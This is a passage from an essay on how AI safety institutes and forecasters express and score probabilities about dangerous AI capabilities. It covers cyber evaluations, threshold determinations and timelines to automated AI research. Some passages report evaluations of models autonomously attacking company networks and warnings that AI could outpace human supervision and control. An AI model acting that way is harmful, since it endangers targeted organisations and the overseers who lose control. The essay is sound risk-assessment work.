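Both systems also separate the probability of an event from the quality of the evidence. UK analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their sources, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a statement explaining what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. The climate panel rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among sources as low, medium or high, then combines these ratings into one of five confidence levels.

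Two evaluators might each put the chance of a model crossing a dangerous-capability threshold at 10%, one after 200 tests and the other after a single conversation with a virologist. A company that has to decide today should treat the two estimates alike. But the second estimate could easily change to 2% or 40% after a week of testing, so a company that can wait should do that testing before it does anything expensive or hard to reverse.

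The UK approach suits capability thresholds better than the climate panel's. The panel's guidance generally reserves likelihood terms for high-confidence findings, and findings about dangerous AI capabilities rarely warrant high confidence. Under the UK system, an analyst can write "unlikely (25–35%), low confidence". A company can use the likelihood to decide whether to act and the confidence rating to judge how much more testing might change the answer. The NCSC assessment gave likelihoods but no confidence ratings, so its readers lacked that second piece of information.

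### How safety institutes report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first overview of test results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report covers two years of work on more than 30 models. AISI uses experts mainly to relate the test scores to human performance. Specialists estimate how long each cyber task would take a person, and people with PhDs answer the science questions to set a baseline. AISI publishes experts' broader opinions separately, for example in a set of interviews about what still prevents AI from automating most mental work.

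This keeps measurements apart from opinions, but it hides disagreement. The error bars mostly show how much a model's results vary between attempts. They don't show whether one specialist would have estimated a task at one hour and another at four, although that difference would change the time horizon.

AISI makes no threshold determination in the report and warns readers not to treat it as a forecast. It says it withheld the details of high-risk tasks and may generally underestimate the most a model can do. The summary gives a doubling time of roughly eight months for cyber tasks, but the main text calls this an estimated upper bound, so the true figure could be shorter. Doubling every eight months means 2.8-fold growth in a year, while doubling every four months would mean eightfold growth. In a May 2026 post, AISI reported that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had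 exceeded its earlier trends.

Readers can also misinterpret a precise figure. AISI found that novices using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with novices using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% succeeded with the internet alone, the figure implies 34% with AI, and if 50% did, it implies 82%. The success rates with and without AI are more useful than the odds ratio for judging whether a model has reached a threshold about helping novices.

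The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, mostly reports how a model compares with others. In July 2026, it and AISI assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institutes estimate would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5.

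The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also listed how the test differed from a real network, including that it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This is a good model for other evaluators because it states the conditions under which the finding holds. But one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

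The assessment doesn't say whether Kimi K3 crosses a danger threshold, and it doesn't record differing expert views. The comparison with US models doesn't settle whether Kimi K3 is dangerous either, since a model can be well behind the leaders and still cross a threshold. The comparison is more useful for estimating delay. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports such an estimate for another Chinese model. If leading US models crossed a threshold in April, a government could expect a similar Chinese model to cross it around December. For cyber skills alone, however, AISI put DeepSeek V4 only four to seven months behind, so an estimate of delay needs to name the capability.

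Politicians can add their own conclusions to a technical evaluation. When CAISI published an evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the announcement from NIST, its parent body, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". The tests measured things such as performance, cost and security, and readers have to separate those results from Lutnick's message.

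### A warning to the Prime Minister

AISI came closer to an overall judgment in November 2026, in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that without a change of direction, AI "could advance faster" than people's ability to supervise and control it (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

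The letter drew on AISI's own tests and on companies' internal data, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post. Its figures include Anthropic's estimate that AI now leads 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and METR's finding that models are improving about twice as fast. Because the letter partly repeats evidence that METR had already published, it isn't fully independent confirmation.

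The quoted conclusion doesn't give a probability or a date, and "could" fits a 2% chance as well as a 70% chance. Burnham read the words "highly uncertain" aloud to a parliamentary committee, but the press release from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), left them out and quoted Burnham as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day, noted that there were reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. Someone who read only the press release would have thought the institute much surer than it was. A range of probabilities would have been harder to leave out than the words "highly uncertain", though the press office could still have omitted it.

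### The international report and the evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2026 has a much wider scope. More than 100 independent experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They work from published studies, so they combine test results with expert judgment as they write, by deciding how much each study supports.

The International AI Safety Report generally describes disagreement in ordinary words. Its first edition, from January 2025, said that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varied greatly, and that some experts considered it implausible while others considered it likely. This is honest, but readers can't tell whether the split was 50 to 50 or 95 to 5, or what the experts meant by "likely".

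The report makes no determinations about individual companies' thresholds, and the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations. The report instead describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The first edition described two partial solutions. Companies and governments can agree in advance on measures that start when certain warning signs appear, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before release.

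The dilemma is easier to resolve when a measure can be undone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and a trial will settle the question in six months. Leaving out a needed safeguard does 19 units of harm a year, and keeping an unneeded one does 1 unit a year. The expected harm of each choice is then:

- waiting for the trial: 0.1 × 19 × 0.5 = 0.95;
- adding the safeguard now and removing it if the trial shows it isn't needed: 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45;
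- adding a safeguard that nobody can remove for five years: 0.9 × 1 × 5 = 4.5.

Given these numbers, a government should require a removable safeguard immediately but wait for the trial before passing a law that would take five years to repeal. Limited evidence is therefore a much stronger argument against permanent rules than against temporary filters or extra logging.

A government needs a probability to use this reasoning. The report's writers could supply one and still avoid recommending a policy, as the climate panel does when it publishes likelihoods. They have much shorter records than climate scientists do, so they would have to attach low confidence to many of their estimates. Those estimates would still be more informative than writing that "some experts" are worried.

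### Rewriting a vague finding

Suppose an evaluator writes, "The model has become considerably more capable, but significant barriers remain, and we consider the risk of autonomous attacks on company networks to be low." Nobody could show that this judgment was wrong, and a company couldn't use it to choose a safeguard. This table gives an invented version that people could use and check.

| Part | Finding |
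| --- | --- |
| Claim | Starting with access to one computer on a defended network of about 200, the model takes over the whole network without human help in at least 10% of attempts |
| Probability | 12%, the mean of five experts' answers (3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 35%) |
| Period | The model and tools available on 1 December 2026; the finding expires on 1 March 2027 |
| Evidence | The model succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts on an undefended network and 0 of 15 on a defended one |
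| Quality | Low confidence, because the evaluators tested only one defended network, and a model with a 10% success rate would fail all 15 attempts about 21% of the time |
| Main assumption | Real attackers do not have much better tools than the evaluators |
| Dissent | The expert who answered 35% points out that the model came within two steps of success four times, and expects better tools to close the gap |
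| Withheld | The network's layout and the weaknesses the model used; all five experts saw them, but outsiders cannot check how realistic the test was |
| What would change it | The results of 20 more attempts on a second defended network: no successes would lower the probability to about 2%, one would raise it to 18% and two to 71% |

The last row assumes that the model succeeds in 10% of attempts if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. Someone who disagrees can redo the calculation with other rates. Committing to these figures before the tests makes it harder for the evaluator to explain away two successes.

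A company that acts at 10% would add its safeguard on this finding, but one that acts at 20% would not. The first company's decision depends on the dissenter, because the median answer is only 8%, below its threshold. It should therefore find out whether the dissenter's argument about tools is right.

The row for the main assumption follows the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, under which analysts should separate judgments based on information from those based only on assumptions, and understand what follows if an assumption is wrong. Here, if attackers do have much better tools, the 15 failures are poor evidence and the probability should be closer to the dissenter's.

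In the row on withheld material, the evaluator should state whether the conclusion depends on that material, as METR did for its redacted assessment of Anthropic. Evaluators can usually disclose this without revealing anything dangerous.

### Whether to give a number

The UK government prefers words in intelligence assessments because a figure such as 55% could look more precise than the evidence allows. For example, a reader could easily think the 12% in the table was measured, when it is the average of five opinions. Numbers are also easy to quote without their context, so a newspaper might report "a 12% chance of an AI takeover of company networks" and leave out the conditions.

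Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) tested some of these worries on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. People who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than people who received words, and more open to gathering further information. If numbers gave decision-makers false certainty, one would expect the opposite. However, when participants made the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the less accurate ones. The people who produce estimates therefore seem to need more protection from false precision than the people who read them, for example through training and test questions with known answers.

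Describing probabilities in vague words also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the ranges that common probability phrases cover. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Those forecasters were answering well-defined questions about the near future, so the loss might be smaller for a judgment about an unprecedented attack.

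For a capability threshold, leaving out the number seems a worse mistake than giving one that is too precise. Without a number, readers supply their own, and a company can choose a phrase that is accurate but reassuring, as Anthropic did in the public version of its August report. An organisation that worries about false precision can round its estimate and publish the spread, such as "about 10%, with experts between 3% and 35%".

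Numbers help much less when the claim is vague. Two experts could agree that there is "a 12% chance that the model poses a serious cyber threat" while imagining completely different events, even though the figure looks more rigorous than "unlikely". If an organisation can't yet define the claim, it should describe what it observed and leave out the probability until it can.

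## Scoring forecasts and revising them

If a forecast makes a clear claim and gives a number, anyone can score it once the outcome is known. Scores show which forecasters and methods to trust next time, and wrong forecasts may show which step of the reasoning went wrong.

### Two scoring rules

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and scores closer to zero are better. Here are three forecasts of an event that happens:

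| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 4% | 0.92 | −3.22 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 4% chance and reports 4% expects a Brier score of about 0.038. Reporting 20% to be safe would worsen the expected score to 0.064.

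The Brier score can't exceed 1, so when an event happens, it penalizes a forecaster who gave it a 4% chance almost as much as one who gave it 0.1%. The logarithmic score has no such limit, so it is better for ruling out dangerous capabilities, where the worst mistake is to be almost certain that a dangerous model is safe.

One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance should still happen one time in 25. An organisation needs dozens of scored forecasts to tell poor judgment from bad luck.

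### Who has been right about AI

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI achieved. The last row treats each outcome as a yes-or-no event.

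| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average logarithmic score* | −1.55 | −2.60 |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts typically gave the real outcome nearly three times the probability that the superforecasters did.

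Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean energy, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI. Superforecasters also did better than specialists at predicting the result of the trial with novices in a biology laboratory.

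Individual forecasters in the tournament didn't beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule. An organisation should therefore start with the trend line and ask anyone whose forecast departs from it to explain why.

The institute's later project, LEAP, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts, including those Todd made as a member, with what happened.

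| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard maths), end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
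| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, a forecast that would get a logarithmic score of −2.66 if the solution holds up.

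Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But a tally made in October 2026 is biased towards this result, because a question about the end of 2026 can settle early only if progress beats the forecast. Forecasts that will turn out too high are still open.

A survey of 421 people about the year 2025 avoids this problem, because every question ran to the end of the year. Most respondents were fairly new to the field and expected human-level AI soon. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (a forecast of 62% against an actual score of 82%), and on OSWorld, a test of computer use (60%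 against 72.6%). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%).

The same people also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during the year, which is close to forecasting a determination. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and all three levels went up. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Many had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with weapons, and some thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report an increase.

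A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Anyone forecasting a threshold crossing should therefore ask separately about the capability and about what the company will announce.

Even Cotra, who came third in that survey, made a forecast of time horizons in January that looked much too conservative within weeks. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra recalls giving a 60% chance that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. METR has since changed its tasks, so nobody can now cleanly score either this forecast or the higher one that replaced it. Scoring them would have been easy if the question had named a version of the task suite and a fallback in case METR retired that version.

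Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. If it doesn't, the forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01.

Short-term accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk was close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

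### Forecasts that ran too fast

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the pace described, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, something the scenario places 20 months after publication would arrive after 31 months. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

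Public figures have made bolder predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of them by September, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failed forecasts include Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The sample is tiny, and the site picks the most publicized claims.

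This record looks far worse than Todd's verdict on company leaders suggests, partly because yes-or-no grading counts a prediction that comes true nine months late the same as one that never does. By August 2026, for example, Claude was writing a large majority of Anthropic's merged code. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. This rule helps with planning, but a company that needs safeguards by a certain date still needs a probability for that date.

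Slower progress than expected has also led forecasters to revise. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that 2025 might bring very fast progress, perhaps an 8-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Models passed 8 hours about six months later.

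### How the AI Futures Project makes its forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published how it combines three forecasting methods, the first of which is simple extrapolation. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. Kokotajlo assumed that the speed-up minus 1 would double every five months. The target was a speed-up of 20 times, the level at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The project calls this milestone the *automated coder*. The speed-up minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date is around May 2028.

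The second method is a structural model. It simulates a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more of the research, which produces better systems sooner. Each run draws different values for unknown quantities, such as how quickly AI improves at choosing worthwhile experiments. Thousands of runs give a distribution of dates.

The last step is an "all-things-considered" judgment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls this step intuition and says the forecasters' overall views are only partly based on their models. Each forecaster adjusts for things the model leaves out. In August, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

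It makes sense for the forecasters to adjust the model's forecast, since every model omits something, but outsiders can't reproduce the adjustment. The project publishes the forecast before and after adjustment, so people can later score both. If the adjusted forecasts are no more accurate than the model's over several years, the forecasters should probably stop adjusting.

### Four revisions in eleven months

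| Date | Forecast | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Eli Lifland), later than in *AI 2027* | A rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on programmers' speed and company revenue, with similar results |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human researchers, probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

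The April change drew on both measurement and judgment. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of new data. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. This judgment about one model removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate, which is roughly a third of the 18-month revision.

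In November the project focused on a harder milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*. This is the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

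METR's figures implied that AI had multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a multiplier that high by November. If METR is right, that forecast scores worse than −3.22.

The forecasters responded with new simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also took only the structural model's runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a multiplier of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

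Filtering is a reasonable way to use new data, but it relies on the model most when the model has failed. Out of every 1,000 runs, fewer than 40 would have reached 1.7 in time. The new forecast uses only these runs, so it assumes that the model is sound and the world is on an unlikely path. Suppose the forecasters had been 90% sure that the model was sound, and that a better model would have given the acceleration a 30% chance. After seeing the acceleration, they should put the chance that their model is unsound at 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.036), or about 45%. The simple extrapolations therefore deserve at least as much weight as the filtered model.

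### Good updating, attachment or overreaction

Forecasters who use evidence well can't predict the direction of their own next revision. If they expect the next report to raise their probability, they should raise it now. This can be tested on a long enough record of probabilities for the same event and deadline. Forecasters who are too attached to earlier numbers respond to only part of the news each time, so their revisions tend to continue in the same direction, while the revisions of forecasters who overreact tend to reverse.

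| Pattern | January | April | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attachment to earlier numbers | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| Overreaction | 10% | 40% | 15% | 38% |

The AI Futures Project's three revisions of 2026 all moved towards earlier dates, which hints at attachment to its previous forecasts. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four. The revisions are also hard to compare, because the milestone changed and in August the project started forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Median dates are poorly suited to this test as well, because they should move later whenever time passes without the event. Few other forecasters have a record better suited to it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that LEAP first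 repeated an earlier question in its eighth wave, in 2026.

The November revision can be tested sooner, because the three explanations predict different things. In the figures the forecasters used, AI was multiplying the old pace by 1.2 in May and by 1.7 in November, so the gain from AI grew from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5. If the gain grew by the same factor over the next six months, it would reach about 2.5, and AI would be multiplying the old pace by roughly 3.5 in May 2027.

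| AI multiplies the pace in May 2027 by | What it would suggest about the November revision |
| --- | --- |
| Well above 3.5 | Still too attached to earlier numbers |
| About 3.5 | About right |
| 1.7 or less | An overreaction |

The new estimate should come from a different evaluator or concern a different company, because METR could make the same mistakes if it repeated its work at Anthropic with the same methods.

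In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people overreacted. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but then noticed that METR had ruled out faster growth only in computing power for training, not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling that computing power would raise the pace 1.24-fold.

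This is a good objection, but its effect is modest. If the pace doubled and extra experiments account for a factor of 1.24, AI still accounts for a factor of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 derived from METR's figures. Tadepalli expects the two causes to matter about equally, which by the same formula would require Anthropic's computing power for experiments to be nearly three times its earlier trend.

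Tadepalli's other main argument is based on how much computing power researchers would give up to keep AI. If AI made them seven times as fast, the formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. However, OpenAI asked them to compare the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the answer leaves out what GPT-5.2 already did for them.

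In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues for a large revision because METR's report, taken at face value, implies that AI is speeding up research much more than Davidson had expected and is also improving faster. Full automation would then be closer and approaching more quickly. Davidson updates only moderately towards the view that progress would keep accelerating after full automation. Tadepalli says the report contains no evidence about whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything.

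How far a forecaster should revise depends heavily on whether they take the finding at face value, because Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a sound report would find a doubling 60% of the time if one will arrive that year and 10% of the time if not. The finding then raises the forecast to 60%. But if there is a 25% chance that the method would have found a doubling either way, the forecast should rise only to 35%.

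Lifland and colleagues' revision seems right in direction but probably too large, especially for AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Public data support a faster pace of progress, but outsiders can't check the evidence about what is causing it. For many safeguards this disagreement doesn't matter, because a company that acts at a 20% probability should act whether the estimate is 35% or 60%.

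### Why forecasters think they were wrong

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also misread low scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test with very low scores can be much closer to saturation than it looks.

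The 2025 survey's largest error was its forecast of annualised revenue at three AI companies. Respondents expected $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that many assumed would have produced only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains a small part of the error. The rest came from revenue growing faster than respondents expected.

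Forecasters also make errors when they apply one trend to different kinds of tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster admits having expected time horizons to be about 4 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks. The actual ratio seems to be around 20 and could be well over 100.

Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model's parameters and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Their hurry to publish is understandable given what they believed, but they changed the forecast before they knew why the old one had failed, so they should expect to revise it again when they find out.

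### Deciding beforehand what would change a forecast

Forecasters can avoid some of these arguments by saying in advance how they would respond to new evidence. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that tried this with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The study measured progress in *effective compute*, or how much more computing power the old methods would have needed to match the new models.

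The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. They then answered again, supposing that AI had already done certain things:

- If AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%.
- If AI beat people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, neither group would learn much, because many already expected this by 2027.
- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

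Month-long projects are therefore a better indicator than RE-Bench for this question, because a good result would remove most of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters' odds would rise by a factor of about 2.5, while the experts' would hardly change, perhaps because most of them already expected AI to succeed.

No result would have settled the groups' disagreement about consequences. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the experts' were above 18%. A gap remained even under an assumed threefold or tenfold acceleration. These numbers are only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some seem to have read the questions differently.

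If forecasters would raise an estimate after one result, they must lower it after the opposite result. For example, the superforecasters might give AI a 30% chance of beating people at month-long projects and plan to raise their estimate from 8% to 18% if it does. They must then lower the estimate to about 4% if it doesn't (0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 3.7 ≈ 8). Forecasters who plan to raise their estimate after a success, but not to lower it after a failure, should already have a higher estimate.

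### A routine for revising forecasts

A company or institute could run the whole process with a few people and a shared file:

1. **Record each forecast with its date.** The entry should give the claim, the deadline, the version of any test, the probability and what the trend alone would predict. Nobody should overwrite old entries. If the definition changes, forecasters should answer both the old and new questions once, so that people can see how much of a revision comes from the wording. Reports must also describe the question correctly. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of one question that involved predicting other people's judgments. A forecast that 30% of a panel will choose some scenario is not a 30% chance of that scenario.
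2. **Add indicators that settle within three to six months.** In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, the author had to turn Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" into something events could prove wrong, then work out what would have to happen along the way. The author wished Anthropic had made such intermediate predictions itself. At least one indicator should come from outside the company.
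3. **Write the update rule before the result arrives.** Suppose forecasters put the chance of a crossing within a year at 20%, and expect a 40% chance that the next model beats a stated score. They might commit to 35% if it does and 10% if it doesn't, which averages to 20%. They can depart from the rule, but they have to write down why.
4. **Forecast again every quarter, and after any surprise.** AI can make this cheap. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse, so it pays to select by track record. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cautions that researchers still need to learn how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how a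 release would change the risk of an attack.
5. **Review the misses twice a year, on a date fixed in advance.** The reviewers should score every forecast that has settled, compare it with the trend, and look at forecasts that ran too fast as well as too slow. For each large miss they should decide whether the cause was old data, a wrong growth rate, a poor link between indicator and event, a change in the question, or plain bad luck. The same cause appearing three times is a reason to change the method.

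Someone other than the forecasters should score the forecasts, particularly when an early date would oblige the company to pay for safeguards. The review should also check every rule-out that relied on a forecast. If a company has been assuming that a threshold is two years away, and its last four forecasts of that kind all gave dates a year too late, it should start preparing now.
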